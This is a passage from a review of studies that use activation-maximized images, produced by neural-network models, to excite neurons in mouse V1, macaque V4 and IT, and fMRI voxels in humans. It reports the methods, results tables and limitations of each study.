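where ω_x and ω_y are its horizontal and vertical frequencies. This filter is weak. Relative to a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, it takes about a third off one that repeats every 4 pixels, whereas a one-pixel Gaussian blur takes off about 70%.

The third method averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights. Noise that differs between the networks partly cancels, while patterns that all four have learned add up. Averaging does not suit someone who wants to understand one particular artificial network, because that network's peculiarities are part of what they want to see.

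### What excited neurons in the mouse

The optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures, and different random starts led to the same image. They looked different from Gabor patches, which are small sets of stripes that fade out towards the edges. In the classical account, V1 neurons respond best to Gabor patches.

Walker and colleagues gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast before showing them to the mice, so an optimized image could not excite a neuron more strongly just by having more extreme pixel values. The table shows how many neurons responded more strongly to their optimized image than to each alternative. The linear filter is the image produced by the same kind of network without its nonlinear steps.

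| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to optimized image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same region | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 |

The optimized images did better in every comparison, although the last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The photograph used for each neuron was the one that the network predicted would excite it most, out of 5,000 new ones. Another photograph could have excited the neuron more if the network underestimated its effect. In the comparisons with photographs, 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph, compared with about four expected by chance, so the network's predictions about which image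 was better were probably wrong for a few neurons.

In each mouse, Walker and colleagues picked the 150 neurons for which the convolutional network had the largest advantage over the linear one, choosing only among neurons that responded reliably and that both kinds of network predicted reasonably well. Because of this selection, the results show that many V1 neurons prefer something more complex than stripes, but not what share do.

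The cropped photographs with the highest predicted responses looked strikingly like the optimized images. This suggests that the patterns are not just a product of the smoothing, since they also occur in natural scenes. Such photographs are rare, though. The network predicted that only about 1.6% of photographs would excite a neuron more than half as much as its optimized image, and 0.04% (two in 5,000) more than three-quarters as much.

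Walker and colleagues also tested how well each image worked as a template for predicting the neuron's responses. They multiplied it pixel by pixel with each of 100 test photographs, added up the products, and compared the sums with the neuron's real responses. The linear filters predicted the responses better than the optimized images did, even though the optimized images excited the neurons more. Walker and colleagues conclude that the optimized images exploit the neuron's nonlinear behaviour and should not be treated as linear filters. This is a reason for caution in reading an optimized image as a description of the neuron, because looking for photographs that resemble the image is similar to template matching, though probably more flexible.

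### Pushing monkey neurons beyond their natural range

*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) reports that optimized images raised the activity of sites in area V4 of macaque monkeys above the levels that natural images produced. V4 is a visual area between V1 and the areas that respond to whole objects. A site is the tissue around one electrode, which may pick up signals from more than one neuron.

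A conference version from the previous year, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, describes an earlier stage of the work in detail. Bashivan and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, kept its weights fixed, and fitted a mapping from its third convolutional layer to the responses recorded at each neural site. They fitted and tested this mapping using 640 pictures of computer-generated objects on unrelated photographic backgrounds.

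Each site had five searches of 700 steps, each starting from different random noise. A site counted as a success if at least one of its five images excited it more than any of the 640 pictures had. This happened at 41 of 62 sites (66%), 29 of 45 in one monkey and 12 of 17 in the other. At 54 sites (87%), at least one image produced more than 95% of the site's strongest response to the pictures. Images for the same site looked alike whatever the starting noise, but they differed between sites.

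"Natural maximum" here means the highest response to 640 pictures of one kind. A larger and more varied collection would probably include some more exciting pictures, which might lower the 66%. The comparison also gave each site five chances to beat the maximum. Still, the optimized images matched or exceeded it in only a few attempts, which would be very unlikely if they worked only on AlexNet.

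Bashivan and colleagues then tried to excite one site while keeping all the others at the level that noise produced. This task, which resembles maximizing a class probability instead of a class score, was much harder. The search for an image failed for 21 of the 62 sites, and only 19 (31%) passed their natural maximum, though the other sites were generally less active than with the ordinary optimized images. The 2019 paper describes the control of whole populations as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

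### Many different images for one neuron

A single optimized image does not show which changes a neuron tolerates. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore made 20 images for each mouse V1 neuron, using a diversity term like that of Cadena and colleagues. They minimized

(1/20) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i / r*, 0) − λ min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j),

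where r_i is the predicted response to image x_i, r* is the predicted response to the single best image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response, and the second pushes the two most similar images apart. Ding and colleagues kept the largest λ for which all 20 images still passed 85%, a stricter rule than Cadena and colleagues' threshold for the average.

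This time, Ding and colleagues used update blurring, applying a Gaussian of width 1 to each gradient. They also reset the image to a fixed contrast after every step and reduced the step size for the last third of the search, which helped limit fine-grained artefacts.

The experiment covered 500 neurons in eight mice. On average, the 20 images excited the real neuron 75% as much as its best image did. The network had predicted 85%, so it slightly overestimated how much variation the neurons tolerate.

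The search began from noisy copies of the best image, so Ding and colleagues tested whether any image close to it would excite the neuron as well as the diverse images did. Their control images differed from the best image in arbitrary directions but were closer to it than any of the 20 diverse images. The controls produced 55% of the response to the diverse images, and equally close natural patches produced 63%. On the network, starting from white noise gave similar sets of images, as did using a different network design or a different way of generating the images. The variety therefore seems to come from the neuron rather than the starting point.

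For some neurons, all 20 images were nearly identical. A few neurons behaved like textbook complex cells, which respond to stripes in any phase. Many showed what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance, in which one part of the neuron's field of view must contain a fixed pattern, while the other can contain almost any crop of a particular texture.

To test this description, they built new images from it. Images that treated the whole field of view as texture produced 31% of the response to the original diverse images, while those that combined a fixed part with a texture part produced 86%. Most of these tests used neurons chosen for their diverse images, but Ding and colleagues report that the findings also held for a random selection of neurons with reliable, well-predicted responses.

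For most neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, which could help the animal detect the edge between an object and its background. Ding and colleagues point out that artificial networks contain similar units, called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. In this case, optimized images led to matching descriptions of units in the brain and in artificial networks.

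They also used a dataset that records both the activity and the wiring of neurons in one mouse. Nguyen and colleagues had judged by eye in 2016 that units in later layers of AlexNet accept more varied images. In the mouse, neurons likewise tended to be more tolerant than the neurons that sent them signals. On a scale where 0 is an ideal simple cell, which accepts only one phase, and 1 is an ideal complex cell, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. The difference between these averages is small and is based on 19 signal-sending neurons.

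These invariances concern textures and shifts, like those that Cadena and colleagues found in the early layers of VGG-19.

### Neurons with a preferred image at each end

Activation maximization can also be reversed to search for the image that lowers a neuron's activity most. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) optimized both kinds of image for neurons in macaque V4, using a convolutional network trained on the neurons' responses to thousands of photographs. They also searched more than a million ImageNet images for the ones predicted to excite or suppress each neuron most.

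Many of the neurons stayed fairly active for most images. For these neurons, the most exciting and most suppressing images each showed a distinct, interpretable feature, and the suppressing feature was often not simply the reverse of the exciting one. Features that excited one neuron often resembled those that suppressed another. Franke and colleagues found the same pattern in macaque V1 and in mouse V1 and higher visual areas.

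The most exciting image for such a neuron shows only half of what it responds to, and the two images together seem to be more informative. When Franke and colleagues arranged photographs by their similarity to the two extremes, the neuron's activity changed smoothly with the distance from each. Photographs very close to the extremes should produce extreme responses because of how they chose the extremes, but that choice doesn't guarantee the gradual change in between.

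In this respect, these neurons appear to be more predictable than the worst case in Geirhos and colleagues' theorem. Other neurons were silent for most images, and their responses depended mainly on how similar an image was to the most exciting ones, so a conventional optimized image leaves out less about them.

### Images for parts of the human brain

Recording single neurons in people requires surgery, so *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Each voxel, the smallest unit of the scan, was a block of tissue about 3 millimetres across containing very many neurons.

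They started from Inception V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and reduced the activations of 21 layers to about 78,000 numbers per image. For each voxel, they fitted a weight for every number, using scans of people who had watched two hours of film clips. The weights act as a new unit on top of the network, which activation maximization can target. They ran the optimization for 2,500 steps, using the Fourier coordinates and random transformations from *Feature Visualization* as a prior.

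Voxels in neighbouring parts of the brain respond to many of the same things. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore rescaled each voxel's weights and subtracted the average over all voxels, so that the image would show what was distinctive about the target.

The images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for an early visual area contained high-contrast patches in the expected part of the picture, those for face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective areas contained buildings and streets. Shinkle and Lescroart did not show these images to anyone in a scanner. They had started the single-voxel searches from a nearly black image and adjusted the colours to make the results easier to interpret, and they leave open how these changes affect real brain responses.

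They did test images made for five whole regions. In two people, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked in a separate group of four people, with significant differences in three regions.

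This success differs from those in mice and monkeys because Shinkle and Lescroart compared the optimized images only with one another, not with photographs. Their test shows that each image selectively excites its target, but not that it excites the target more than a good photograph would. For example, a photograph of a face would also excite a face-selective region.

### From neurons back to artificial units

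In the animal experiments, optimized images excited real neurons, usually more than photographs or simple patterns did. This is evidence that the images are not only artefacts of the network that produced them. The V4 experiment is the most relevant to artificial networks, because it computed gradients through features that AlexNet had learned for classifying photographs. The mouse networks were trained on the neurons' responses and were much shallower than the classifiers that are hardest to visualize.

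The experiments do not test whether people understand the images. No one was asked to look at an optimized image and predict the neuron's response to a new photograph, a task on which optimized images did no better than photographs for artificial units. In the brain experiments, smoothing can help by removing noise that affects only the model. In an artificial network, that noise excites the unit being studied, so removing it makes the image easier to read but leaves out part of the unit's behaviour.

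The choice of network also affects how well the optimized images control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area that responds to objects. The two predicted the neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of images meant to raise a neuron's activity in steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. Images made with the adversarially trained network's gradients controlled the neurons much better, producing precise, graded responses. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that such networks give readable images without a regularizer.
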